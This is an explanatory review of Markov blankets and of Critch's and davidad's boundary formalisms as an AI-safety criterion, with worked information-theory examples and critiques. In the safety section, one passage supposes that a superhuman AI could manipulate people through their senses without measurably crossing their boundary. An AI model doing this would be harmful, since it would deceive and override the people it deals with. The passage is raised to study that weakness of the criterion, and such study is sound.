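Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, illustrate the original purpose of Markov blankets with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm. The alarm can be set off by a power surge or by movement in the house, which a burglar or a neighbour's cat can cause. Another neighbour, John, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The blanket of John's call is the alarm and the tinnitus. Anyone who knows the state of both can work out how likely John is to call without considering burglars, cats or the electricity supply. A statistician can therefore use a blanket to decide which variables to leave out of a calculation. Every variable in a model like this has a blanket, and so does every group of variables, including groups that nobody would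 think of as a thing.

### Friston's four kinds of state

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to separate a living thing from its surroundings. He divides the states of the world into internal states, external states and the blanket between them. Sensory states are the part of the blanket that external states influence directly. The rest are active states, which typically influence what is outside. In an electronic thermostat, the sensor's reading would be a sensory state, the relay's position an active state, the contents of the chip internal and the room external.

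In his 2013 paper "Life as we know it", Friston tried to show such a division arising without a designer. The paper simulates particles that move through a thick fluid and affect one another through short-range mechanical and electrochemical forces. A third of them cannot exert electrochemical force on the others. Once the particles have settled into a blob, Friston tabulates which ones affect which electrochemically. He counts the eight most densely connected as internal and uses Pearl's rule to find their blanket, which consists of their parents, their children and their children's other parents. In a picture of the result, the blanket particles surround the internal ones much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

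The blanket is one ingredient of Friston's free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things persist. A living thing has to keep quantities such as its temperature within limits, so it must avoid sensory states that would be improbable for a creature of its kind. The improbability of a sensory state $y$, measured as $-\log p(y)$, is its surprisal. Free energy is a quantity that is never smaller than surprisal:

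$$F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid y)\big)-\log p(y)$$

Here $x$ stands for the external states and $q(x)$ for the probabilities that the internal states encode about them. The first term measures how far $q(x)$ is from the correct probabilities given $y$, and it is zero when they agree. The internal states can lower $F$ by improving $q$, which corresponds to perception. The active states can lower it by changing the world so that a more probable $y$ arrives, which corresponds to action. We can then describe whatever is inside the blanket as if it were making inferences about external states that it does not interact with directly.

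Many authors have drawn much larger conclusions from this. Bruineberg and colleagues collect examples in which blankets supposedly settle where minds, organisms, societies and the Earth's climate system begin and end. In one, Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues propose that we can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent that gathers evidence for its own existence. If that were right, we could test whether any system is an agent using only statistics.

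### A line on the map

Bruineberg and colleagues think that the term "Markov blanket" is used for two different ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a property of a diagram drawn to make a calculation easier, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be an actual boundary in the world. They compare the first to a contour line on a map and the second to a river, and object that authors switch from one to the other without an argument.

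Critics argue that the Markov blanket in Friston's simulated soup partly reflects modelling choices. His table of which particles influence each other records electrochemical influences and ignores mechanical ones, although both move the particles. A different threshold for what counts as an influence would also produce a different table. The choice of eight internal particles seems to have been largely a matter of convenience, and because the forces act only at short range, it is unsurprising that the particles next to those eight come out as their blanket. Friston and colleagues have since written that any such system has a vast number of possible partitions, and that the partition depends on which internal states one starts from.

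In a second example, a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer. In a simple diagram of the reflex, either the hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make the neurons in the spine fire, and the leg then kicks. If we take the command as the internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which are its child, and the hammer, which is the neurons' other parent. The doctor's hammer is then a sensory state on the patient's boundary, just as Ben's switch was in the blanket of Ann's switch.

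Adding detail to the diagram does not solve the problem. The hammer hits a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine, and in a diagram with these steps the muscle's signal would replace the hammer. But there is always a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The diagram gives no reason to stop at the skin, so anyone who stops there is relying on prior knowledge of where the patient ends.

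In the coin example, whether a researcher finds a blanket depends on which variables they observe. Suppose that a researcher cannot see $B$ and has only a written record of it, which is wrong 10% of the time. If the record and $V$ both show heads, $E$ is heads with probability 89%. If the record shows heads and $V$ shows tails, the probability is 50%. $V$ still gives information about $E$ when the record is known, so the record is not a blanket, even though $B$ is and the coins behave exactly as before.

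Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses blankets must treat them either as a tool for analysing models or as real edges. The first use is harmless but doesn't show where agents end. The second requires a justification for starting from one model rather than another, and most of the case for where the edges lie will rest on that justification. Some authors have tried to avoid this choice by counting only the blankets of systems that minimize free energy. This hardly excludes anything, because researchers have given free-energy descriptions of enzyme reactions, the climate and the Watt governor, a mechanical device that keeps an engine at a steady speed.

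### Feedback

Pearl's diagrams contain no loops, but a thermostat warms the room whose temperature it senses, and living things are coupled to their surroundings in the same circular way. In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue that blankets are rare in such systems. They accept the other criticisms but think the critics concede too much, because both sides tend to assume that if an inside and an outside interact only through a physical layer, such as a cell membrane, that layer must be a Markov blanket.

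A small example shows how the assumption can fail. Let $E$, $B$ and $V$ now be numbers that change in steps:

$$E_{t+1}=\tfrac12B_t+\text{noise},\qquad V_{t+1}=\tfrac12B_t+\text{noise},\qquad B_{t+1}=\tfrac12E_t+\tfrac12V_t+\text{noise}$$

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1. $E$ and $V$ influence each other only through $B$. In the long run, however, the correlation between $E$ and $V$ at any one moment is $\tfrac13$, and knowing $B$ at that moment does not reduce it. This is because $E$ and $V$ both depend on the previous value of $B$, and the present value gives no information about the previous one. Given that previous value, $E$ and $V$ are independent. The previous value of $B$ is therefore a blanket of a sort, but no snapshot of the system at a single moment contains it.

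The present state of a similar system would have a blanket if the system changed continuously instead of in steps, with equal noise in each part and influences equally strong in both directions. Aguilera and Buckley argue that living systems are rarely like this, because their influences are usually stronger in one direction than the other and they operate far from equilibrium. In the linear systems that Aguilera and Buckley analysed with colleagues, most parameter settings gave no blanket, even though inside and outside had no direct connection. Friston and colleagues have proposed extra conditions that would guarantee a blanket, but the same analysis suggests that feedback makes those conditions even harder to meet.

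The result covers only linear systems, although Aguilera and Buckley expect nonlinear ones to widen the gap. It also doesn't rule blankets out. Some systems with feedback do have them, and finding that organisms are among these would be a discovery about biology. But the result shifts the burden of proof to anyone who says that a membrane is a Markov blanket, because that is a statistical claim that could be false, and looking at the membrane under a microscope doesn't settle it. Another commentator, Hesp, suggests looking for the right conditions in systems whose neighbouring parts change at different speeds.

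### Defences of blankets

The journal published more than thirty commentaries with the article by Bruineberg and colleagues. One commentator argues that a general theory of agents need not deliver a single boundary, and that relying on further assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to treat blankets as mere tools. The first point is sensible, because a corporation and the people in it can all be agents, and a method that found only one boundary would miss some of them. But accepting it means giving up the hope that made blankets attractive, which was that the mathematics alone would determine the boundary.

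Alex Kiefer and Jakob Hohwy defend the reality of blankets more directly. In their view, a scientific theory represents part of the world by sharing its structure. On a map, contour lines do this just as rivers do, since a walker who sees the lines close together expects a steep climb. A scientist's interests may determine which patterns of dependence to study, but the patterns exist whether or not anyone studies them.

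The coins seem to bear this out. $B$ screens off $V$ from $E$, but a faulty record of $B$ does not. A realist can accept both as facts about the coins, but they give no reason to call one of the screening variables the edge of an agent. Kiefer and Hohwy do not really claim otherwise. They write that we can tell organisms from their environments well enough without the free energy principle, and that the principle is interesting because it explains how a system keeps its boundary intact, "however initially identified".

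Julian Kiverstein and Michael Kirchhoff accuse the critics of a "literalist fallacy". They argue that a model can approximately describe a real boundary, as other idealized models describe real things, even though the organism doesn't literally contain a piece of mathematics. They agree that the scientist chooses where to put the blanket, but argue that the scientist's explanatory interests guide the choice, so it isn't arbitrary. This reply is fair but incomplete. Bruineberg and colleagues had treated literalism and realism separately, and had asked realists for a principled reason to prefer one model. Explanatory interests do supply a reason, but it differs from scientist to scientist.

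Inês Hipólito and Thomas van Es are happy with that outcome. They say we might study a baseball player, the ball and the field to explain how the player catches a fly ball, and would add the other players and the score to explain how the player plays the game. They consider neither system the true one and see no use for an answer that goes beyond what the research needs.

### Rocks, webs and liver cells

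A Markov blanket would not be enough to make something an agent, even if every doubt about models and feedback were resolved. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, an essay for alignment researchers, gives the example of a rock, which has a reasonably clear boundary that usually lasts much longer than a living thing's.

A commenter on the essay replied that a rock's boundary isn't very robust, because hitting the rock with a hammer destroys the boundary, whereas a person hit with a hammer is injured but still exists. This reply uses the blanket only to identify the object being disturbed. Its test for agency is whether the object recovers, which is Flint's test for an optimizing system and doesn't require a blanket.

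The other gap is that there are too many blankets, and they move. The philosopher Andy Clark made this point before the critique appeared, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017). He was responding to Hohwy, who had argued that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends, for the most part, in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions about movement. The rest of the body, and everything beyond it, would then lie outside the mind's blanket. Clark accepts that organisms have blankets but argues that they mark "neither a unique nor a stationary boundary".

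Blankets nest inside one another. A liver cell has one and so does the liver, and each microbe in a human body has its own. A spider also has one, and Clark thinks we could defensibly draw another around the spider and its web, since the web helps keep the spider alive. The boundary can also change within a day. A blind person's cane is part of the system that gathers evidence while the person is using it, but becomes part of the outside world once the person has lost it. In Clark's view, which boundary we emphasize depends on what we want to explain.

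Clark also has a case in which the formalism cannot be used to choose between two boundaries. Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces and found that those people then read emotional sentences more slowly, so facial movements seem to contribute to understanding the sentences. The movements could be part of the thinking or only an input to it. We can rephrase this as a question about whether the face lies inside or outside the mind's Markov blanket, but Clark says this brings us no closer to an answer. Richard Menary and Alexander Gillett, who largely side with Bruineberg and colleagues, make the same complaint in general terms. They argue that a Pearl blanket fits Hohwy's fixed boundary at the skull and Clark's shifting one equally well, so it gives us no basis for choosing between them.

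Movement is also a problem, because a fixed set of variables will not keep matching an agent that moves through space, as *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* discusses.

### Membranes that replace themselves

Friston contrasts a cell, whose surface may be a blanket, with a candle flame, which cannot have one because gas molecules constantly leave it. Kathryn Nave, another commentator, points out that cells are more like flames than this suggests. Cells continually take in pieces of their membranes and replace them. Researchers estimate that one slime mould replaces its whole membrane every four to ten minutes. A blanket made of particular molecules would therefore vanish long before the cell died. One could instead define the blanket by the role its molecules play, but one would first have to identify the cell's organization, and Nave doubts that the blanket adds much after that.

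Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues describe the same problem using the example of a cell. A cell builds its own membrane and swims towards sugar to get what it needs to keep building it. In Friston's theory, a system acts through its blanket, so the blanket must exist before the system can act. But a living thing's boundary is also a result of what it does. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the theory describes the finished boundary and leaves out what produces it.

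Work from 2026 has not closed the gap, and some of it assumes the gap will remain. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary objects. The blanket of a cup is its surface, which consists of the wall, rim and handle. Possati distinguishes Pearl's formal property, Friston's reading of it as a physical boundary, and an algorithm by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead for finding blankets in data. The algorithm takes measurements from many points over time and labels each point as inside, outside or blanket. It requires that the inside and the outside have no direct influence on each other from one step to the next. This condition is weaker than independence at a single moment, and the system of three numbers above meets it.

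The algorithm answers part of the critique, since it can find a boundary that nobody marked beforehand. But Possati observes that it returns whichever blanket best fits the data, which may not be the one a designer needs, and therefore adds requirements about what the object has to do. When the data are weak, these requirements largely determine the boundary, and when the data carry no information, they determine it entirely. Designers can reasonably use a purpose to choose the boundary because they already have one, but someone trying to learn from the data whether they contain an agent, and whose purposes it has, can't supply the purpose first. Having a blanket also isn't enough to make something an agent, since cups and rocks have blankets too.

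López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) go further in *A Matter of Time*. Their theory of biological agency treats blankets as "derived modeling tools", which can describe a boundary but cannot by themselves show which systems produce their own. Pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the same kind of probabilistic description. López-Díaz and Gershenson instead consider whether a system regenerates the parts that hold it together, whether it would fall apart if it stopped regenerating them, and whether its goals come from this need to keep going. A thermostat does not qualify because its function comes from the person who uses it. A system that meets these criteria is an agent only if it also anticipates, adjusting how it interacts with its environment to what may happen next.

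This standard comes from biology and fits machines poorly. A robot that moves a vase did not make its own casing, and it is not obvious that this makes it less of an agent. But the standard separates cases that Markov blankets do not distinguish, such as a cell and a rock, and researchers can apply it by intervening. If a biologist stops a cell from making new membrane, its boundary will eventually fail. No corresponding experiment can be done on a rock, because a rock does nothing to maintain its surface.

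## Boundary proposals in alignment writing, 2022 to 2026

Andrew Critch's definition of a living system includes the work of maintaining its boundary, which Markov blankets leave out. Critch developed the idea for AI safety in a series of essays. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a guide by Chris Lakin, dates the first essay to July 2022 and the mathematical definition to October. Examples of boundaries include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer network firewalls and national borders. Critch avoids the word "agent" because many living systems are not very agentic, even when it makes sense to say they have preferences.

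### Viscera, boundary and environment

Critch starts by treating the whole world as a Markov chain, a series of states in which each depends only on the one before. The state $W_t$ includes everything in the world at time $t$.

The next step divides each state into four:

$$W_t\;\leftrightarrow\;(V_t,\,A_t,\,P_t,\,E_t)$$

$V$ is the viscera, or interior. $A$ is the active boundary, the features of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, which we can read as the system's actions. $P$ is the passive boundary, the features that the environment mainly controls, which we can read as perceptions. $E$ is the environment. The four correspond closely to Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states, so in the electronic thermostat they are the chip, the relay, the sensor and the room. Every state of the world must match exactly one combination of the four. Because this is a factorization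 of states rather than a partition of objects, the four need not occupy separate regions of space.

Critch then specifies which of the four can directly influence which from one step to the next.

| Next state of | May depend on the present | Must not depend directly on the present |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera and active boundary | viscera, active boundary, passive boundary | environment |
| Passive boundary and environment | active boundary, passive boundary, environment | viscera |

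The room can therefore affect the chip only through the sensor, and the chip can affect the room only through the relay. The table describes influence between steps, so it avoids the problem Aguilera and Buckley found with snapshots of a single moment.

Real boundaries leak. If the room gets hot enough to disturb the chip's circuits, the room has changed the viscera without going through the sensor. If the chip gives off radio noise that lets a listener work out what it will do next, the viscera have affected the environment without going through the relay. Critch calls the inward leak infiltration and the outward leak exfiltration, and measures them with conditional mutual information, which is how much one thing tells us about another when we already know a third:

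$$\text{Infil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \,\big|\, V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

$$\text{Exfil}=\operatorname*{Agg}_{t}\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \,\big|\, A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

Infiltration is the information that the environment's present state gives about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state gives. "Agg" stands for a way of combining the steps, such as taking the average or the maximum. When both quantities are zero, the table holds exactly. Critch calls a boundary with low values an "approximate directed Markov blanket", directed because it has separate channels for influence going in and out.

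Garrabrant had thought of boundaries as symmetrical, and credited Critch's arrows with showing how much of a mistake that was. But the definitions still have a mirror symmetry, as Altair's setting did. Swapping $V$ with $E$ and $A$ with $P$ turns infiltration into exfiltration, so the definitions don't yet identify which side is the organism.

### A leak of 0.07 bits

Coins can show how the measure works. Let $E$ be a fair coin, and let the boundary $B$ copy it with a 10% rate of error. $V$ copies $B$ exactly, except that one time in five it bypasses the boundary and copies $E$ instead. $B$ plays the part of the passive boundary, and there is only one step. In 1,000 runs we would expect these counts:

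| $B$ | $E$ | Runs with $V$ heads | Runs with $V$ tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 450 | 0 |
| heads | tails | 40 | 10 |
| tails | heads | 10 | 40 |
| tails | tails | 0 | 450 |

The leak makes $V$ differ from $B$ in 20 runs, and in each the difference shows that $B$ copied the coin wrongly. Without the leak, $V$ would always match $B$, and the infiltration would be zero.

To get the infiltration, we compare how uncertain $V$ is when we know only $B$ with how uncertain it is when we also know $E$. Writing $H$ for uncertainty in bits, $V$ matches $B$ 98% of the time, which gives $H(V\mid B)=0.141$. If we also know $E$, then $V$ is certain in the 900 runs where $B$ is right. In the other 100 runs it matches $B$ 80% of the time, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, or 0.072 averaged over all the runs. So

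$$I(V;E\mid B)=H(V\mid B)-H(V\mid B,E)=0.141-0.072\approx 0.07\text{ bits}$$

This is small for a leak that occurs one time in five, because when $B$ is right, copying the coin and copying the boundary give the same result. The leak removes about 15% of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that $B$ leaves about $E$.

When leaks are rare, the maximum over steps differs greatly from the average. If only one step in a thousand leaks, the maximum is still 0.07 bits, but the average is 0.00007 bits. A single stab wound would likewise barely change an average taken over a long life.

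The figure also depends on what tends to happen in the environment. If the coin always lands heads, the infiltration is zero because there is nothing to learn about the coin, even though $V$ still copies $E$ one time in five. A commenter on Critch's definition ran into this problem with Lenia, a smooth relative of the Game of Life. If the measurements come only from worlds where a glider crosses empty space, so little happens that many unsuitable ways of dividing the world would show almost no infiltration. Adding projectiles for the glider to dodge would probably rule these out, but someone has to decide which hazards to add and how often they occur. The commenter concluded that the probabilities should come from stable mechanisms in the world, and that interventions would make a better test. In the coin example, an experimenter would set the coin to tails and check whether $V$ ever changes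 while $B$ stays the same.

### A rule that has to keep working

So far, the definition describes a boundary but not a living system. For that, Critch adds a decision rule, which takes the present state of the system and gives probabilities for its next state:

$$r:\ (V_t,A_t,P_t)\;\longmapsto\;\text{probabilities for }(V_{t+1},A_{t+1})$$

The rule doesn't take $E$ as an input, so using it to predict the system means assuming that the environment has no direct effect on the system's decisions. A good fit means that the rule predicts what the system does, however bad its decisions are. For example, a rule could perfectly fit a thermostat that always overheats the room.

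Critch allows several measures of a rule's error, including the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the number of extra bits of surprise from relying on the rule instead of the true probabilities. With this measure, the smallest error any rule can achieve at a single step equals the infiltration at that step, so no rule can describe a system perfectly unless the infiltration is zero. In the coin example, the best rule that sees only $B$ predicts a match with probability 98%, and it does 0.07 bits worse than a prediction that also uses $E$.

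The system's decisions must also preserve the division into four parts. If a bacterium's decision rule leads it into bleach, its membrane dissolves and nothing in the world corresponds to its viscera or boundary anymore, so the rule has nothing left to predict. Critch counts a rule as a good fit for a stretch of time only if its error stays small throughout, which requires low infiltration and choices that don't destroy the system. This is deliberately circular, since the system has to perpetuate the sense in which it makes decisions. A matching "situation rule" predicts the passive boundary and the environment without using the viscera. If the situation rule also stays accurate, the environment is hospitable enough for the organism, which Critch suggests as a definition of having a niche. The organism needs both rules to stay accurate to survive, so neither rule may do too much damage to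 its own future accuracy or the other's.

Flint could describe the same bacterium as part of an optimizing system that tends towards states containing living bacteria, but Critch needs the boundary to specify what survives. Critch's account also differs from Friston's, because Critch doubts that organisms minimize surprise or anything else, and thinks many of them settle for what is good enough.

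However, the formal conditions seem too broad. Critch says that the form of the decision rule doesn't matter, only its inputs and outputs. The rule "stay as you are" predicts the inside of a rock very well and never puts the rock's surface at risk, so a rock appears to qualify unless "decision" means more than its mathematical definition. The rock would still fail López-Díaz and Gershenson's test, because it doesn't regenerate itself.

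### Two-way features and slow clocks

Garrabrant admired the definition but doubted that a boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. He suggested defining the active part as the smallest part that carries all the information from the viscera, and the perceptive part as the smallest part that carries all the information from the environment. The two parts would together cover the boundary, but they might overlap.

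Critch replied that the definition already lets each part be a little of both, since it depends only on which side has more control. He said one could break the boundary into a huge number of small features and use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to decide whether the viscera or the environment controls each one more. The parts would then cover everything without overlapping. Garrabrant, who had been responding to an old draft, agreed that such a split was possible but found it too approximate. He expected some features to feel as if both sides controlled them, or neither.

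When a person pushes a door, the pressure in their hand depends on both their effort and the door. If we count the pressure as active, the door's contribution is infiltration. If we count it as passive, the person's contribution is exfiltration, unless it first passes through another feature we have listed as active, such as a nerve signal. A feature that both sides control directly therefore produces a leak whether we count it as active or passive.

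Garrabrant also objected that the definition treats time as a single line along which a thing persists. In his view, time and boundaries are both mostly a matter of some events screening off others, so a theory of boundaries has to get time right. Critch mentioned that one could later add a parameter for the length of a time step, but did not think it crucial.

The measured infiltration can depend heavily on the length of a step. Suppose that someone tosses a new coin at every step, that $B$ copies the previous coin with a 10% error rate, and that $V$ copies the previous value of $B$ exactly. Nothing bypasses the boundary, and the infiltration is zero. If we record the system only at every second step, however, the result of a toss has time to pass through $B$ and reach $V$ between records. The value of $B$ in the earlier record is too old to account for it, so the formula gives 0.53 bits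 of infiltration, more than seven times the figure for the real leak above. Recording more often removes this false leak, but whoever chooses the interval has to know how quickly the boundary passes information on.

The alignment researcher davidad, who has done most to turn Critch's definition into a safety plan, shares this worry. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (Lakin and davidad, 2024), davidad calls a single clock for the whole world "clearly inadequate" and would prefer a partial order, which records whether one event can influence another without putting all events on one timeline. Garrabrant would go further and remove time from the definition. Davidad thinks this might be necessary but is even harder to work out.

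### The grasshopper

Sam Eisenstat devised a more basic objection, which concerns agents that move. Demski published it in 2023, aiming it mainly at Critch. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Lakin's summary of a conversation with Demski, explains the objection with the example of a grasshopper that may hop in one of two directions, depending on what it senses.

Suppose each variable in a model describes one small region of space at one time. A Markov blanket is then a set of these regions that screens off the regions inside it from those outside. We want the blanket and its inside to contain a whole grasshopper and nothing else. This is easy before the grasshopper hops, but afterwards it could be on the left or on the right. If we include both places, we include some empty air, and if we leave out either, we may miss the grasshopper. The problem grows with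 every hop. After ten hops, each one place to the left or right, the grasshopper could be in any of eleven places, ten of which would be empty.

Watching where the grasshopper goes doesn't help us find its blanket, because a blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before any values are observed. Once we know every value, all the variables are trivially independent and any set of them is a blanket. The method works for something that stays still, such as a thermostat on a wall, or moves along a predictable path, but almost anything we would want to call an agent changes course in response to what it meets. Demski argued that if we gave the model a variable that stands for the grasshopper wherever it is, we would already have identified the grasshopper and would not need a blanket to find it.

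John Wentworth replied that the argument assumes too narrow an idea of a blanket. It rules out "structural" blankets, which are sets of variables in the original diagram, but any quantity calculated from those variables can serve as a blanket if it makes two parts of the world independent. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface, for example, has a definite value in every possible history, even though the surface's location varies between histories. Wentworth also granted that the simplest set-up is missing something about the agent's location. Demski thought this granted too much, since we could know that surface temperature, surface lighting and so on form a blanket without knowing where the surface is.

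Demski then withdrew the essay, noting that its argument had needlessly assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Another commenter had pointed out that Critch's boundary is already a derived quantity, because it is a function of the whole world's state.

After the withdrawal, Demski still thought that derived blankets might lose causal direction, which Critch's inputs and outputs depend on. When a blanket consists of variables in a causal diagram, the arrows show which parts carry influence inwards and which carry it outwards, but a quantity calculated from many scattered variables may not have clear arrows. According to Demski, Eisenstat was also only somewhat satisfied by Wentworth's reply.

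In a simple case, derived variables keep their direction of influence. Let the viscera be the grasshopper's hunger, the active boundary its next hop, and the passive boundary the brightness on either side of it. The environment contains the pattern of light and, oddly, the grasshopper's own position, but this gives the arrows the right direction. The hop changes the position, the position and the light determine what the grasshopper sees next, and what it sees, together with its hunger, determines the next hop. No influence goes around the boundary. So movement alone doesn't make Critch's definition fail, though nobody has shown in general when derived variables keep their direction.

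In the discussion of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023), a reader argued that the best model of a grasshopper uses properties such as its hunger, temperature and distance from attractive smells, and that a hop to the left or right changes these properties without changing its boundary. Choosing these properties takes some knowledge of grasshoppers, and Lakin asked how an AI system would locate them.

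### Labels that move

The closest thing to an answer comes from outside alignment research. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, let the labels "inside", "outside" and "blanket" change over time. A particle can be inside an object at one time and outside it later, as long as it is part of the blanket in between. This permits an enormous number of blankets, so Beck and Ramstead prefer the labels that give the simplest description of how the whole system changes.

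They trained the algorithm on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse. In the most common result, it labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary. The labels moved along the stationary fuse, so the algorithm had found a blanket for something Friston had said could not have one. The variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, as the grasshopper's position did in the example above.

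The algorithm doesn't always find a single answer. Another test used a Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball swinging in at one end knocks out a ball at the other. The most common labelling treated the moving balls as the object, with a boundary that appeared only briefly, around collisions. The next most common treated the stationary balls as the boundary, the ball on one side as the object and the ball on the other as the environment. Both labellings match ways people see the toy. Beck and Ramstead rank results by a statistical score. For the fuse, this score strongly favoured the flame over less sensible alternatives.

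The version they tested assumes linear dynamics, and they warn against relying on it for prediction. They claim only that good labels are useful for predicting and compressing data, not that the labels have metaphysical significance. This makes some progress on Lakin's question, because nobody gave the algorithm the flame's location. But a flame is not an agent, and the algorithm doesn't search for anything like Critch's decision rule. Its equations also treat the two sides of a blanket alike, so one could swap the labels "object" and "environment".

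### Boundaries as a safety criterion

Critch wanted a definition of this kind because people's preferences are hard to discover and differ from person to person, whereas mutual information and causation mean the same to everyone. An AI could respect a bacterium's boundary by leaving its membrane intact, without finding out what the bacterium prefers. Critch suspects that respect for boundaries tends to emerge as a norm wherever living systems interact, and that a theorem to this effect exists, but labels the idea speculation.

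In December 2022, davidad gave boundaries a role in the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for safe AI. One of the plan's assumptions, quoted in Lakin's compilation, is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It holds that an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely if certain features of the world's future, simple enough for people to understand, were all kept near zero. Davidad's main candidates for these features are violations of people's boundaries. In *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Lakin proposed defining a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket.

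Boundary proposals aim for basic security rather than a good life. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (Lakin, 2023) quotes davidad's idea of a "night watchman", a dominant AI that would guarantee its citizens a baseline of security and do nothing else. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports davidad's view that such a system could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which happens inside a person's Markov blanket. The same essay objects that no finite list of prohibitions would ensure existential safety, and that a rule such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could lead to a dystopia.

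In the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (Lakin, 2024), a reader asked which of several acts would "pierce" a person's boundary. Davidad, who replied along with Lakin, wrote that an act pierces the boundary if it makes a model that respects the boundary predict worse than the best model that has the same parts but allows influences to cross. This is close to the coin calculation, where a prediction from $B$ alone differed by 0.07 bits from one that also used $E$. Davidad answered the particular cases as follows.

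| Act | Does it pierce the boundary? | Davidad's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Ordinary speech arrives through the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying all of someone's sources of food | Almost surely not | An AI would need separate goals, such as providing food and clean water |
| Not sharing a cure with someone who is dying | Definitely not | Failing to help doesn't count as having an impact |
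| Enclosing someone's house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets, and the model would go on expecting that |
| Showing someone an advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the effect is within the normal range of human interaction |

The example of sealing someone inside a house with concrete shows that this test is stricter than infiltration. The person still learns about the walls by seeing and touching them, so nothing seems to bypass the passive boundary. Davidad's answer depends on the model including the assumption that people can move around.

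Davidad regards the advertisement example as a weak point of the whole concept. In Critch's formula, anything that passes through the passive boundary adds nothing to infiltration, whatever it then does to the viscera. A reader of *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* similarly objected that it is little comfort to know an attacker can reach you only through your senses. A superhuman AI might be able to talk people into almost anything. Davidad suggested either forbidding such systems any communication with people or finding a separate criterion for deception, and asked for more work on the problem.

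Viruses raise a similar difficulty, because cells often let them in. A participant in the discussion could not distinguish this from taking in food without mentioning the cell's preferences. Infiltration doesn't separate the two cases, but Critch's full definition might, because a virus that takes over a cell and bursts it ends the cell's decision rule, while food helps maintain it.

Some boundary crossings are welcome. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Each opens its membrane because its own decision rule leads it to, so the exchange crosses both boundaries without violating either. Davidad gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a surgeon cut out a tumour, and worries that an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation. Avoiding this requires "boundary protocols", rules by which a system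 can consent to a crossing. In 2024 davidad did not yet see how to work out their mathematics.

A person can also be harmed without anything crossing their boundary. One commenter pointed out that someone could hurt a man by secretly hurting people he cares about, which would affect nothing inside his boundary. Another thought that any definition would either leave easy ways to torture someone without piercing the membrane or extend the membrane so far that people pierced one another's all the time. A third correctly replied that nobody had shown this for every possible definition. Given these examples, though, the burden is on supporters to produce a definition that avoids both problems.

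### Which boundaries deserve protection

Boundaries nest and overlap, as Clark argued about the spider and its web, so a safety criterion must specify which ones count. In davidad's scheme, cancer is an internal matter because the boundary surrounds the body. If each healthy cell had its own boundary, a tumour that invaded neighbouring tissue would violate many boundaries.

A commenter on Lakin's 2024 essay argued that a friendship, a family, a company or a city also has a boundary, since its members act to some extent as a unit. The commenter wanted a formula that added up all possible boundaries and gave most of the weight to those of individual humans, without anyone specifying this in advance. Lakin asked why not specify it. The commenter accepted specifying it as a fallback, but worried about dogs and about people whom those in charge had left off the list. Lakin also observed that people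 don't care about most possible Markov blankets.

In a comment on Lakin and davidad's dialogue, Evan Miyazono argued that some choices between boundaries are matters of preference. Property rights and the limits of a municipality depend on culture and local law, so an AI could adopt the boundaries that the law already protects. Miyazono raised similar questions about the body, asking when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary and how much of a toxin one may give someone before it counts as a violation, given that everyone breathes out carbon dioxide near other people.

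Another commenter questioned Critch's choice to begin with boundaries, and would first consider the situation and the goal, then work out which boundaries would be effective. The commenter noted that boundaries form gradually as a child grows up and fade as a person dies, and that two people locked in a closet can't maintain any personal space.

These replies weaken the case for boundaries as an alternative to preferences. Two people who agree on the variables, the time step and the probabilities will calculate the same infiltration for any given body, cell or town. They may still disagree about which of these an AI should protect, and the calculation can't settle that because the answer depends on what they value.

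Few people have worked on any of this. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey from that December, estimated that the boundaries agenda occupied the equivalent of half a full-time researcher. It listed Lakin's posts as the year's only output and found no published critiques. Two workshops, one conceptual and one mathematical, also took place in 2024. The posts listed in *Boundaries (membranes) for AI safety*, an index that Lakin keeps under the name Chipmonk, date from 2023 and 2024.

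Little direct follow-up appeared in 2025 and 2026, and the most relevant technical work builds on other traditions. Beck and Ramstead start from Friston's free energy principle. Lewandowski and colleagues, whose patches of the Game of Life need a ring of cells around them, call their construction a "boundaried Markov process". They compare it with Markov blankets and with open Markov processes, in which probability can flow in and out through designated boundary states. They study agents that are smaller than the world they have to learn about, and don't use the construction to decide whom an AI should protect.

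## How moving the boundary changes which entity is the agent

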